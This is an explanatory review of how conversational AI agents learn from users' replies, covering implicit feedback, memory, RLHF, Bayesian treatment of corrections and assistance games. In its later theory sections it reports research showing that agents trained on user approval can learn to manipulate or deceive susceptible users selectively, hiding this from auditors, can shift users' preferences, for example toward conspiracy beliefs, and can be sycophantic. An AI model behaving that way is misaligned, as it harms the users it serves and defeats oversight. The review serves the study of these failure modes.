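# Learning from what users say: how AI agents draw preferences, corrections and facts from conversation without ratings, and what can go wrong

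## What it means to learn from people's replies

Conversational AI agents, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT, improve partly through contact with their users. The best-known method is to collect ratings, either by asking someone to score an answer or by putting a thumbs-up button under it, and then adjust the system towards answers that score well. An agent can also learn from the conversation itself by asking people what they want, acting on their corrections, and picking up facts they mention in passing. Researchers tried this well before chatbots were widely used. It has become more attractive since, because companies have logs of many conversations but ratings for very few of them.

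Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a chart, gets one, and then writes, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses this request as an example of feedback that occurs naturally in conversation. The user gave no rating, but the request implies that the first chart fell short. It also identifies what was missing, so a developer could do more with it than with a thumbs-down.

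Researchers use the term "implicit feedback" for evidence about the quality of a response that they infer from what a person says or does next, without a rating. Much of the difficulty in learning from this evidence is that the person may not have meant their next message as feedback.

### What a reply can carry

A reply can contain a judgment of the last response, information about what the user wants, or a claim about the world. The y-axis request is mostly information about what the user wants, but it also implies mild criticism of the last response. "Great chart" would only be a judgment. A statement that the sales figures are in thousands of euros would be a claim about the world, and its truth wouldn't depend on who the user is.

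An agent should treat factual claims, preferences and verdicts differently. A claim about the world can be wrong, and one person's word is weak evidence for changing what the agent tells everybody. Users are much more reliable about what they want from a chart, but the next user may want something else. A verdict mixes fact and preference, since someone can dislike a correct chart because it shows bad news.

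In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) formalise how a learner can infer what a teacher wants from free-form language. They distinguish three types of feedback. Evaluative feedback judges behaviour ("Good job"), imperative feedback names what the learner should have done ("You should have gone to the living room"), and descriptive feedback explains the teacher's likes and dislikes ("I don't like seeing you in the kitchen"). They treat all three as evidence of what the teacher wants, and mention facts about how the world works only in a footnote.

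The mathematics is simple enough to follow on the chart. Let φ be a list of ones and zeros recording which features an action has, and let w hold how much the teacher cares about each feature. The value of the action to the teacher is then the weighted sum

R = w · φ.

The learner cannot see w. From each message it extracts a sentiment score ζ, positive or negative, and a list f of the features that the message concerns. It assumes that

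ζ ~ N(f · w, σ²),

meaning that the sentiment equals the teacher's liking for those features plus some noise, and it shifts its estimate of w towards values that would explain the sentiment. "Bad chart" sets f to everything about the chart: the colours, the scale, the title, the missing label. The learner has to spread the blame across all of them and would need many more charts to find the culprit. The request for a y-axis label puts the blame on one feature straight away.

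To see how people teach when nobody restricts their language, Sumers and colleagues had 104 pairs play a game in which one player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes. The other player, who alone could see what the shapes were worth, sent chat messages after each of ten rounds. Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive in 34% and imperative in 6%. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and move to praise as their partner improved. Unlike the user with the chart, who only wants a chart, these players knew they were teaching, and their bonus depended on how well the learner did.

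Gweon, Fan and Kim (2023), in *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn*, use "teacher" to mean anyone whose behaviour a learner can learn from, which includes a user replying to an AI agent. In their account, people learn from others by reasoning about what the teacher knows and intends. They describe experiments in which a knowledgeable adult shows a child one function of a toy. The child concludes that the toy has no other functions and explores it less than a child whose teacher was unfamiliar with the toy or stopped partway through.

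An agent could make the same inference about the chart and assume that, because the user mentioned only the y-axis, everything else is fine. That inference works when a teacher is trying to be complete, but a user may have stopped at the first thing that annoyed them. Gweon and colleagues also point out that a learner can check what it hears against what it already knows, and give less weight to a teacher who seems ignorant or malicious. An agent that talks to strangers needs something like this for claims about the world.

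### Where the lesson is kept

Most current agents run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next small piece of text. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that turn input into predictions. Developers first train the model on general text (pre-training), then shape it into a usable assistant (post-training). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists both stages and further improvement after release.

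The y-axis lesson can stay in the current conversation. The model reads the whole exchange before each response, so it can redraw the chart with a label and probably label the next chart too. Its weights do not change, and the lesson is lost when the conversation ends.

The agent can also keep the lesson in a stored memory about one user. ChatGPT does this in two ways, according to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*. Saved memories hold details that a user has explicitly asked it to remember. A separate setting lets it draw on past chats, so it may bring up Thai food when someone who once mentioned liking it asks what to have for lunch. ChatGPT could remember in either way that this user likes labelled axes. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a background process that has picked out useful information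 from past conversations since April 2025, so a passing remark can enter memory without the user asking. The article also gives OpenAI's own figure for how well the system follows users' preferences, which rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it.

The lesson can also go into the model's weights, where it affects everyone who uses the model. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations, unless they opt out. Users can't find and remove a lesson in the weights as they can an entry in memory, and one person's preference for labelled axes also reaches people who never wanted them.

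These places are connected. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* states that the company may also use memories to improve its models for everyone, though users can turn this off. A mistaken belief about one person's charts inconveniences that person, but training a model on the same mistake from many logged conversations changes the product.

### How training uses feedback

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights. In the simplest version, the examples are good responses for the model to imitate. A developer could pair the user's original request with the labelled chart and train the model to produce that chart the first time.

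Reinforcement learning trains a system with scores instead of examples to copy. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward actions more likely. For a language model, the action is a response. No formula exists for how helpful a response is, so somebody has to supply the reward.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score that a model is trained to raise comes from people's judgements. Annotators, usually paid and working from written guidelines, rate responses or choose between them. They cannot judge every response produced during training, so developers use their judgements to train a reward model, which predicts how good a person would find a response. The language model then trains against those predictions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, argues that annotators'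 goals and values often differ from those of the users they stand in for. The reward model also only approximates people's judgements, so training will reinforce responses that it wrongly rates highly.

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same request with one marked as better. A user's reply can produce such a pair without an annotator. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a model reads the user's complaint or request and revises its earlier response. The revision becomes the preferred response and the original the rejected one. In the running example, the labelled chart is preferred to the unlabelled one as an answer to the first request. Following the reply does not always improve the response, so Jin and colleagues discard any revision that a reward model scores below the original. They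 then train the model directly on the pairs, making it more likely to give the preferred response and less likely to give the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model.

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labeled. Labeling costs money or tries people's patience, so the learner picks the examples whose labels would teach it most. Similarly, an agent that already labels every chart axis gains nothing by asking about axis labels, but it might gain a lot by asking whether the user wants a logarithmic scale.

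### Ratings and replies compared

The case for ratings is that people give them on purpose and anyone can count them. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents*, a 2024 survey, similarly says that scores and comparisons are relatively simple to use, and that researchers have found it harder to use all the information in language.

But few people rate anything. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), Nam, Salawa and Chandra studied a coding assistant that Google's own developers use, which has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on every response. Over nine weeks, 372 developers wrote about 36,000 messages in some 6,300 conversations. They used the buttons on about 200 turns, or 0.6%, and in 2% of conversations. The sample included only people who had made more than ten requests, so these were fairly regular users. On Meta's public chatbot, Han and colleagues found that about 0.1%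 of the model's messages received a "love" reaction, a heart that users can add by holding down on a message. That figure doesn't include other kinds of ratings. Han and colleagues call the heart implicit feedback, but it is closer to a rating because users choose to put it on a particular message. Users of an earlier research chatbot gave ratings more often. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), they liked 3% to 4% of turns and disliked about 3%.

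The few ratings that users give are also spread unevenly across kinds of conversation. Hearts on Meta's chatbot cluster in emotional companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly. Someone fixing a chart seems unlikely to leave one. Even deliberate ratings can be unreliable. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) describes a competition for Amazon's Alexa in which users scored whole conversations from 1 to 5. Some clearly bad conversations got good scores, and some clearly good ones got bad scores. When crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, reviewed users' ratings of the smaller BlenderBot 3 model, they agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes.

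A thumbs-down also doesn't show what went wrong. BlenderBot 3 had a menu that was meant to collect this information, with reasons such as off topic, incorrect, rude, or looks like spam. But the user with the unlabelled axis would have had to pick "other", which would not have identified the problem.

Replies take no extra effort from the user, and they can be specific. In the Google logs, about 83% of developers' messages followed a response from the assistant and so could contain feedback on it. An automatic sentiment classifier found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of all messages, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating. But tone is a crude measure. The classifier tended to label pasted error messages as angry until Nam and colleagues added a step to remove them, and its labels matched human judgement in 75% of a checked sample. A polite request for a y-axis label could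 easily be classed as neutral, as most messages were. The two signals agreed more often than chance would predict, but only 32 turns had both a thumbs rating and a non-neutral tone. Nam and colleagues add that both signals reflect what the user thought of the response, and a correct answer can still frustrate a user.

Reading the content of a reply instead of its tone helps, but one reply is still not enough to show what the agent should learn from it. Suppose a user asks for a label on a chart's axis. Every chart may need one, in which case the agent made a mistake and the correction belongs in the model's weights. This user may always want labels while others don't care, in which case the preference belongs in a memory. Or the user may have been happy with the chart and then remembered that it was going into a slide deck, in which case the agent should keep nothing beyond the conversation.

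Learning from replies also raises a question of consent, because a user who asks for a label is trying to get the label, not to train a model. Pressing a feedback button is more deliberate, and OpenAI treats it that way. Users who have opted out of training can still press thumbs up or down, and their feedback then includes the entire conversation. Jin and colleagues expect people to offer more feedback in their messages once they know that models learn from it. That seems plausible, but it would make replies less like ordinary conversation, which was much of their appeal as evidence.

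### The self-feeding chatbot

Learning from a conversation partner is older than today's chatbots. In experiments from 2016 and 2017, question-answering systems learned from a teacher's remarks, such as "Yes, that's right!", partly by trying to predict what the teacher would say next. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, applied this to small talk, where many responses can be good, in a system they called the self-feeding chatbot.

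At each turn the chatbot estimated, from the conversation so far, how satisfied its partner was, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate was above 0.5, it carried on and saved the partner's message as an example of how to converse. If the estimate was below 0.5, it asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and saved the answer. Hancock and colleagues then retrained the chatbot on the 60,000 examples of each kind that it had collected.

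The agent had to pick the right next message out of 20 candidates. The additional material raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7% when it started with 20,000 ordinary human conversation examples, but only from 44.7% to 46.3% when it started with the full 131,000. Adding 20,000 answers to the question helped about as much as adding 60,000 messages from partners who seemed content, even though nearly half the answers were suggestions, instructions or lists of options rather than usable lines of conversation.

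Hancock and colleagues found that a partner's reaction is a better guide to when a model should ask for feedback than the model's own uncertainty. A classifier that read the reaction detected mistakes with an F1 score (which combines how many mistakes a method catches with how many of its alarms are correct) of 0.84 after only 1,000 training examples. Relying on the model's uncertainty gave 0.56 at best. A mistake is easier to notice once someone has said "What are you talking about?" than to predict. Answers collected after a round of retraining also helped slightly more than answers gathered all at once, by 0.4 points. Hancock and colleagues liken this to active learning, because the new answers target the current model's failures.

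Some of the result depends on conditions that a public chatbot would lack. The partners were crowdworkers, whose job was to chat, and a user waiting for a chart may have less patience for "What should I have said instead?" The method also still used ratings, since the satisfaction classifier learned from scores of 1 to 5 that crowdworkers gave beforehand. The useful training material came from what the human partners wrote. When the chatbot trained on its own responses, accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7%, even though only responses that seemed to satisfy the partner were included.

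Later evidence on learning from replies comes from different kinds of work. Theoretical work derives what an agent should ask and believe from assumptions about people that may not hold. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a question or a correction, but mostly use small tasks and recruited participants. A field experiment tested learning from replies with the public, using an agent on Instagram. Conversation logs show what users write of their own accord, and training studies test whether models improve when they learn from it. Companies' accounts of products in use cover far more people, but outsiders can check little of what the companies report. Researchers studying manipulation rely mostly on simulated users, which are language models playing the part of a person. This avoids harming real people, but they might not react the same way. Case reports of failures show that something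 can go wrong, but not how often it does.

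## What theory says about asking, believing and influencing people

The theory relevant to learning from users' replies comes from statistics, economics and decision theory, and some of it is decades older than chatbots. Its derivations are usually sound, so when its conclusions are wrong, it is mostly because people don't behave as the theorists assumed.

### How far one reply should move the agent

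Suppose an agent is 80% sure of its answer to a factual question, and the user says the answer is wrong. The agent can treat this reply as testimony by comparing how often users object to wrong answers with how often they object to right ones.

Say that users object to 90% of wrong answers and to 20% of right ones. Out of 100 answers like this one, 80 are right, and users object to 16 of those. The other 20 are wrong, and users object to 18. So 16 of the 34 objections concern right answers, and the agent's confidence should fall from 80% to about 47%. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. It is easiest to reuse in terms of odds:

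odds after the reply = odds before × P(reply | answer right) / P(reply | answer wrong)

The agent starts at odds of 4 to 1 that it is right. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.2/0.9, gives odds of 8 to 9.

If users are careless, they might object to 60% of right answers while still catching 90% of the errors. Then 48 of every 66 objections would concern right answers, and an objection would lower the agent's confidence only to about 73%. The agent therefore has to know how often people complain without cause, as well as how often they notice mistakes. Unfounded complaints should be much rarer when users complain that a chart isn't the kind they wanted. If they make this complaint about only 1% of the charts that were what they wanted, a single complaint should lower the agent's confidence from 80% to about 4%.

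Silence is also evidence that an answer is right, but it is weaker than it looks because many people who notice an error just leave. With the original users, an answer that draws no objection is right 97% of the time. If half of all users never object to anything, silence raises confidence only to 87%. An objection is still equally strong evidence of an error, because the rate of objections has halved for right and wrong answers alike.

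If a second user of the original kind also objects, the odds are multiplied by 2/9 again and confidence falls to about 16.5%. This assumes the two users are independent, meaning that once the agent knows whether the answer is right, one user's reply doesn't help it predict the other's. If the second user only repeats the first, they would object whether or not the answer was right, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and confidence stays at 47%. If they copy half the time and judge for themselves the other half, confidence falls to 36%.

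Corrections can also lack independence for reasons other than copying. Two strangers may have read the same wrong article or share a common misconception, and an organised group may send the same correction many times. An agent that counted ten coordinated objections as independent would put the chance that its answer was right at about one in 850,000, when it had evidence from only one source.

### Working out whose word is good

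The agent seldom knows these error rates in advance, and often has no known answers to measure them against. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate them from agreement among the sources. Their method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority view, and measures each source's errors against that guess. It then guesses the answers again, giving more weight to the sources that made fewer errors, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

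It can seem odd that agreement alone is enough, but the simplest case fits in a few lines. Take three users who answer many yes/no questions, each equally accurate whether the truth is yes or no. If a user is right a share a of the time, let x = 2a − 1, so that x is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. For two users who err independently,

2 × (share of questions on which they agree) − 1 = x₁ · x₂

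Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 74% of questions, Ann and Cal on 58%, and Ben and Cal on 56%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying Ann's two products and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is Ann's x squared, so her x is 0.8 and she is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for Ben and 60% for Cal. (The figures would fit equally well if all three were mostly wrong, so the method also has to assume that people do better than chance.)

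Copying does more damage here than it did to a single belief. If Ben simply repeats whatever Cal says, the two agree on every question, and each agrees with Ann on 58%. The same arithmetic then gives Ben and Cal an accuracy of 100% and Ann, by far the best source, an accuracy of 58%. A coordinated group could therefore not only outvote a good source but also teach the system to distrust that source on later questions.

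An agent can also revise its view of a user from a single exchange by comparing what they say with what it already believes. Suppose half of users are careful and half careless, with the error rates above. After one objection, the agent's confidence in its answer should fall from 80% to 64%, and the probability that this user is careless should rise from 50% to 66%. Attributing part of the disagreement to the user is reasonable if 80% was a fair estimate. But an agent that was wrongly 99% sure would stay about 98% sure and conclude that the user was probably careless, and it would do the same with the next person who tried to correct it.

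A source can also mislead without saying anything false, and a rule that counts only false statements would miss this. Gweon and colleagues report that children rated a teacher who showed one function of a toy as less helpful when the toy had several functions than when it had only one.

### When a question is worth asking

An agent doesn't have to wait for people to object. It can ask, but this takes up the user's time. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961) and Ronald Howard (1966) worked out how to price information by the decisions it improves, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to agents built on language models. Let b stand for the agent's current beliefs about what the user wants, and V(b) for the best payoff it can expect by acting on them now. A question q has possible answers y, each with probability p(y), and each would leave the agent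 with revised beliefs b_y. If asking costs the user c in time and effort, then

net value of q = Σ p(y) · V(b_y) − V(b) − c

The agent works out the value of each question it could ask. If the highest value is above zero, it asks that question. Otherwise, it acts without asking.

A user asks for "a chart of sales by region", and the agent thinks it 70% likely that they want bars and 30% likely that they want a map. The right chart is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the agent acts without asking, its best choice is bars, with an expected value of 0.7. If the user's answer would settle the matter, asking raises the expected value to 1, so the question is worth asking when the interruption subtracts less than 0.3. People sometimes misread a question or answer carelessly. If the answer is right only 90% of the time, following it has an expected value of 0.9, and the interruption has to subtract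 less than 0.2. If the answer is right only 70% of the time, asking gains nothing, because even if the user said "map", the two charts would be equally likely to be right.

The value of asking also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Imagine an agent that is 95% sure which folder a user wants deleted, where deleting the right one is worth 1 and deleting the wrong one is worth −20. Acting on its best guess has an expected payoff of −0.05, which is worse than the 0 it gets by doing nothing. A reliable answer would raise the payoff to 1, a gain more than three times as large as in the chart case, although the agent is much more confident. Dong and colleagues therefore argue against the common practice of asking whenever confidence drops below a fixed threshold, since designers would need a different threshold for every task.

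Another common practice is to ask whatever would teach the agent most. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) choose questions by expected information gain, which is the average drop in uncertainty that an answer brings. A 50/50 question has 1 bit of uncertainty, and the 70/30 choice between bars and a map has about 0.88. So an agent that ranked questions by information alone would ask whether the chart was for a manager or a colleague, if it thought the two equally likely, before it asked which chart to draw, even if both readers would get the same chart. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to information gain in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. It has less force against Handa and colleagues' own use, which is to learn a reader's taste in news articles, because general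 knowledge about a person is sensible to collect when an agent will face many later decisions that it can't foresee.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also point out that earlier work on clarifying questions mostly treats the agent's first attempt as final. In a chat, the user can look at the result and correct it. This can be better than asking first, because every user has to answer a question but only those the agent misread have to write a correction. Suppose getting the right chart is worth 1, and having to answer a question first lowers that to 0.9. If the agent draws bars straight away, the 70% of users who wanted bars get 1. The other 30% have to write a correction, and if that takes off 0.2, they get 0.8. The average is 0.94, so the agent should draw bars without asking.

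That result depends on the user noticing and correcting the mistake. If only half of the people who got the wrong chart correct it, and the other half get nothing of value, the average falls to 0.82 and asking first is better. The result also depends on the action being reversible, which deleting a folder may not be. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests, an agent that made this comparison asked less when corrections were possible, but language models played the users. Their method also evaluates only one step ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only because it prepares for a better one.

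They also prove that a question never has negative value if asking carries no penalty and the answer leaves the agent's options unchanged, because the agent can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. The proof assumes that the agent knows how reliable the answers are. If it expects answers to the chart question to be right 90% of the time, but they are right only 60% of the time, it will follow every answer and score 0.6. It would have scored 0.7 without asking.

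### Reading choices as evidence of what people want

Most of what an agent could learn about people comes from things they do without being asked. To use this evidence it needs a model of how wants lead to behaviour. Assuming that people always pick what is best for them would not work, because a single slip would then rule out the truth. The usual alternative is noisily rational choice: people tend to pick better options, and their mistakes become rarer as the mistakes get more costly. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that a person picks option c as

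P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ open to the person. The function r gives the value the person places on what the agent does, and this is what the agent is trying to learn. The symbol ψ translates an option into agent behaviour, since a sentence or a button press has no value until it leads to something. The number β sets how reliably the person chooses well. If one chart is worth 1 to a user and another is worth 0, the formula has the user picking the better one half the time when β is 0, 73% of the time when β is 1, and 95% of the time when β is 3. With two options it reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, the standard model of paired comparisons, which Handa and colleagues use to interpret answers.

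The agent then uses Bayes' rule to weight each candidate r in proportion to how well it predicts what the person did. The calculation has the same form as the one for testimony, except that the evidence can be any choice, not just a statement.

Jeon and colleagues' main contribution is to show how much behaviour fits this pattern once one considers what else the person could have done. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it on. Switching it off makes it stand still from then on, while leaving it on lets it do whatever it was about to do. The robot can therefore infer that the person preferred it to stand still, and that its plan was a bad one. The same reasoning applies to spoken instructions, a push on a robot's arm, and even the state of a room, since shoes lined up by a door suggest that somebody wanted them there. These choices are implicit because nobody gave the person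 a list of options.

So the agent has to guess the menu, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make its inferences worse. Suppose a charting tool draws in blue unless the user changes the colour. The agent starts with even odds that the user prefers blue or green, assumes β = 3, and sees the user leave three charts blue. If the user knew about the colour setting, each chart multiplies the odds for blue by about 20, giving roughly 8,000 to 1 after three charts. If the user never found the setting, the charts would have stayed blue whatever the user liked, and the odds should still be even. More charts only make the mistaken agent more certain. A wrong β causes a similar but milder problem. An agent that assumes 3 when the true figure is 1 gives each choice between the two colours three times the weight it should.

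*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that what a robot learns from an action depends on the person's entire policy, meaning what they would do in every situation and with every goal. A single reply doesn't reveal that policy.

### When people choose what they do not want

In models of noisy choice, mistakes are still assumed to be random and to cancel out over time. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider mistakes that all point the same way. Their example is a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping somebody will take it away.

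One model of an online platform splits each user into an impulsive side and a considered side. The considered side gets value from items such as posts or videos until it has had enough, and would then rather leave. But after each item, the impulsive side may keep the user there for the next one. The considered side can foresee this when it decides whether to visit the platform at all.

A worked example of their model shows what a designer could get wrong. Suppose each item is worth 1.2 to the considered side while it is still interested, the same time spent elsewhere is worth 1, and interest lasts for ten items on average. If impulse then takes control 50% of the time, the user stays for one extra item on average and wastes that time. The session lasts 11 items and leaves the user 1 unit better off. If the platform makes its content more compulsive, so that impulse takes control 60% of the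 time, sessions lengthen to 11.5 items but the benefit falls to 0.5. If it instead makes its content more interesting, so that interest lasts for 10.5 items, sessions also lengthen to 11.5 items but the benefit rises to 1.1. A platform that measures only session length can't tell these changes apart. As content becomes more compulsive, the platform sees engagement rise until impulse takes control more than two-thirds of the time, at which point the considered side expects to lose from every visit and quits.

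Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that sincerely wants its users to be happy, so the harm comes entirely from misreading their behaviour. Engagement can still be a useful signal in their account, because people sometimes choose things they also want on reflection. They also assume that what people want on reflection is what they really want, which a user might dispute. Their model is of feeds of posts and videos, but an agent that counted another message as a sign of satisfaction could misread its users in a similar way, since people also keep writing to a chatbot when it hasn't yet given them what they need.

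### A reply as evidence and a reply as reward

So far the agent has used replies to find out something else, such as whether an answer was right or which chart to draw. Training can instead make the reply itself the agent's goal. The two designs can reward very different behaviour even when they use the same conversations.

The assistance game is the clearest model of the design that treats replies as evidence. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it for a human and a robot. At the start, the human's goal θ is drawn at random from a set of possible goals. Only the human sees θ, but both know how likely each goal was. They then act, watch each other, and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. Because the robot's reward is the human's actual reward, it does best by working out what the human wants and providing it. A robot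 that learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning should fetch coffee rather than copy the desire and want coffee itself.

In this game the human also has a reason to teach. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a human makes two office supplies while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 each of paperclips and staples. If the human values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49, they would make two staples when working alone, worth 1.02. A robot that assumed the human was only maximising the value of their own output would infer that they prefer staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. So a cooperative person may deliberately act differently from how they would alone, and a robot that treats this as their ordinary behaviour will misunderstand it.

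For a long time, assistance games were too hard to solve at any realistic size. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that most earlier examples had around ten possible goals or fewer, and addresses a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰. Researchers have also applied the framework to language agents. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, for example, use an assistance game to compare asking with acting.

Suppose an agent can flatter users by wording its answers so that 95% of them reply approvingly whether the answer is right or wrong. For an agent in an assistance game, approval then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the agent gains nothing and loses a way of finding out about its mistakes. More generally, an agent that updates by Bayes' rule can't expect in advance to become more confident by arranging good news for itself, because the replies that would raise its confidence and those that would lower it balance out on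 average. Of the two kinds of agent, only the one whose reward is the approval itself gains directly by changing what people say, because the flattering wording earns it more reward.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, argue that this incentive comes with any training method that maximises a signal from people. They give several reasons why an agent can game people's replies. People like to have their views confirmed, and they react to how an answer feels now, though its effects may come later. They often can't see everything the agent did, and some give misleading feedback on purpose.

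It might seem that most users' good judgement would protect the rest. Suppose honest answers score 0.8 with everyone, and a manipulative answer scores 1.0 with the 2% of users who are open to it and 0.1 with everybody else. An agent that manipulates everyone averages

0.02 × 1.0 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.118

which is far worse than honesty. But an agent that manipulates only the 2% and is honest with the rest averages

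0.02 × 1.0 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.804

This is higher than 0.8, so training will favour it if the agent can tell the users apart, even imperfectly. The manipulative answer has the higher expected score with any user who is more than about 78% likely to be open to it, and people might well reveal enough about themselves in a conversation for the agent to be that sure.

The other users' honest reactions have taught the agent to restrict the manipulation, but they haven't reduced the incentive for it. They have also made the manipulation harder to find. The average score has moved by only 0.004, and an auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no manipulation. Still, the arithmetic shows only what training would favour. Training can't reinforce an answer that the agent never produces, and noise in real scores could hide such a small difference. Williams and colleagues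 did find this kind of targeting when 2% of their simulated users were open to manipulation.

### When the agent changes what people want

The assistance game avoids this problem partly because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat θ, the human's goal, as fixed, so the robot can learn it but can't alter it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences differ from one round to the next. If an agent's own actions can change people's preferences, even an agent that aims only to satisfy people can succeed either by giving them what they already want or by changing what they want to match what it provides.

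*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this situation formally. In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who would initially rate being shown them at −100. Once exposed, he becomes a believer and rates each further exposure at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them loses 100 at the first step, breaks even at the second and is ahead from the third, so if it plans three or more steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him. Bob's replies would all be sincere, so checking them for honesty would not reveal the problem.

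Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people. A shorter horizon leaves the system no time to benefit from converting Bob, and it rules out other kinds of influence that take many steps. But some influence has an immediate effect. Clickbait gets a better response today and erodes trust later, and only a system that plans further ahead will account for that loss.

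Designers could instead decide whether to count Bob's preferences from before exposure, those from afterwards, or some combination. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find a serious weakness in each.

| What the agent maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Ratings by the person as they are at each moment | Pays the agent for moving people to tastes that are easier to satisfy |
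| Ratings by the person as they end up | Ignores everything they wanted earlier, so manipulation can pay even in a single step |
| Ratings by the person as they start out | Holds people to old preferences and overrides later changes of mind |
| Ratings by the person as they would have become without the agent | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still push them off it |
| Ratings at each moment, with no effect allowed on how preferences develop | May leave the agent little it can do |
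| The rating of the next step only | Misses delayed harm and makes the agent less capable |
| Ratings by one set of preferences that designers judge to be correct | Somebody has to choose that set, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| Improvement by the standards of every self the person could become | Often leaves doing nothing as the only acceptable policy |

Using the person's starting preferences seems the safest of these, because the agent then gains nothing from making Bob easier to please. Carroll and colleagues give two cases against it. In the first, Bob already believes the conspiracy theories when he starts using the system, so it will try to keep him believing them and to win him back if he begins to doubt. Relearning his preferences from time to time would not help, because he would ask for more of the same. In the second, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit,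 a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

The last objective in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The agent may influence someone only if every version of that person, before and after the influence, would be at least as well off as with no agent. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one that no other passing policy improves on for every version. A maths tutor could probably pass, since few people regret learning algebra. But with Bob the only policy that passes is to do nothing, because each version of him objects to what the other wants. Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers should ask whether to build a system that has no acceptable action.

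They compare some of these objectives to current practice, though they note that the match is loose. Recommendation systems that maximise clicks resemble the objective that rates each moment as it happens. Ordinary RLHF resembles the objective based on how people end up, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. On this view, sycophancy, where a model tells people what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests, is an early and fairly mild case of the same problem.

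The examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues present them only as proof that each objective can fail. They think AI systems might reach acceptable compromises, as people do when they help friends whose wants are changing without having settled the philosophical questions. But their analysis assumes that the designer already knows what a person would prefer in every state of mind. A deployed agent would have to estimate this from what people tell it, after its own earlier answers had begun to affect what they say.

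## Experiments on agents that ask people what they want

The most direct way for an agent to find out what someone wants is to ask, and since 2023 researchers have tested how well language models do this. Real people answered the questions in a few of the experiments, but in most, another language model played the user, because training a model to ask takes thousands of conversations and people are slow and expensive. A simulated user answers every question, however many there are, and starts with a written statement of its preferences, whereas few real users have written down what they want.

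### A language model as the interviewer

Older systems that learned people's tastes, including those that used active learning, mostly asked people to label examples. People can also describe their preferences in writing, but they leave things out. Someone who says they enjoy articles about tennis may follow the professional circuit or may want to improve their own serve. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) proposed having a language model ask about such gaps. They named the method generative active task elicitation (GATE). It is "generative" because the model writes its own questions instead of picking them from a prepared list.

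The interviewer was OpenAI's GPT-4. At each step it received a description of the subject, the transcript so far, and instructions to write the most informative question it could about something it had not yet covered, in words a non-expert would understand. The interview ended after five minutes, and the person then answered yes or no to a set of new cases. GPT-4 read the transcript and estimated the probability that the person had said yes to each case. An estimate of 80% scored 0.8 if the person had said yes and 0.2 if they had said no.

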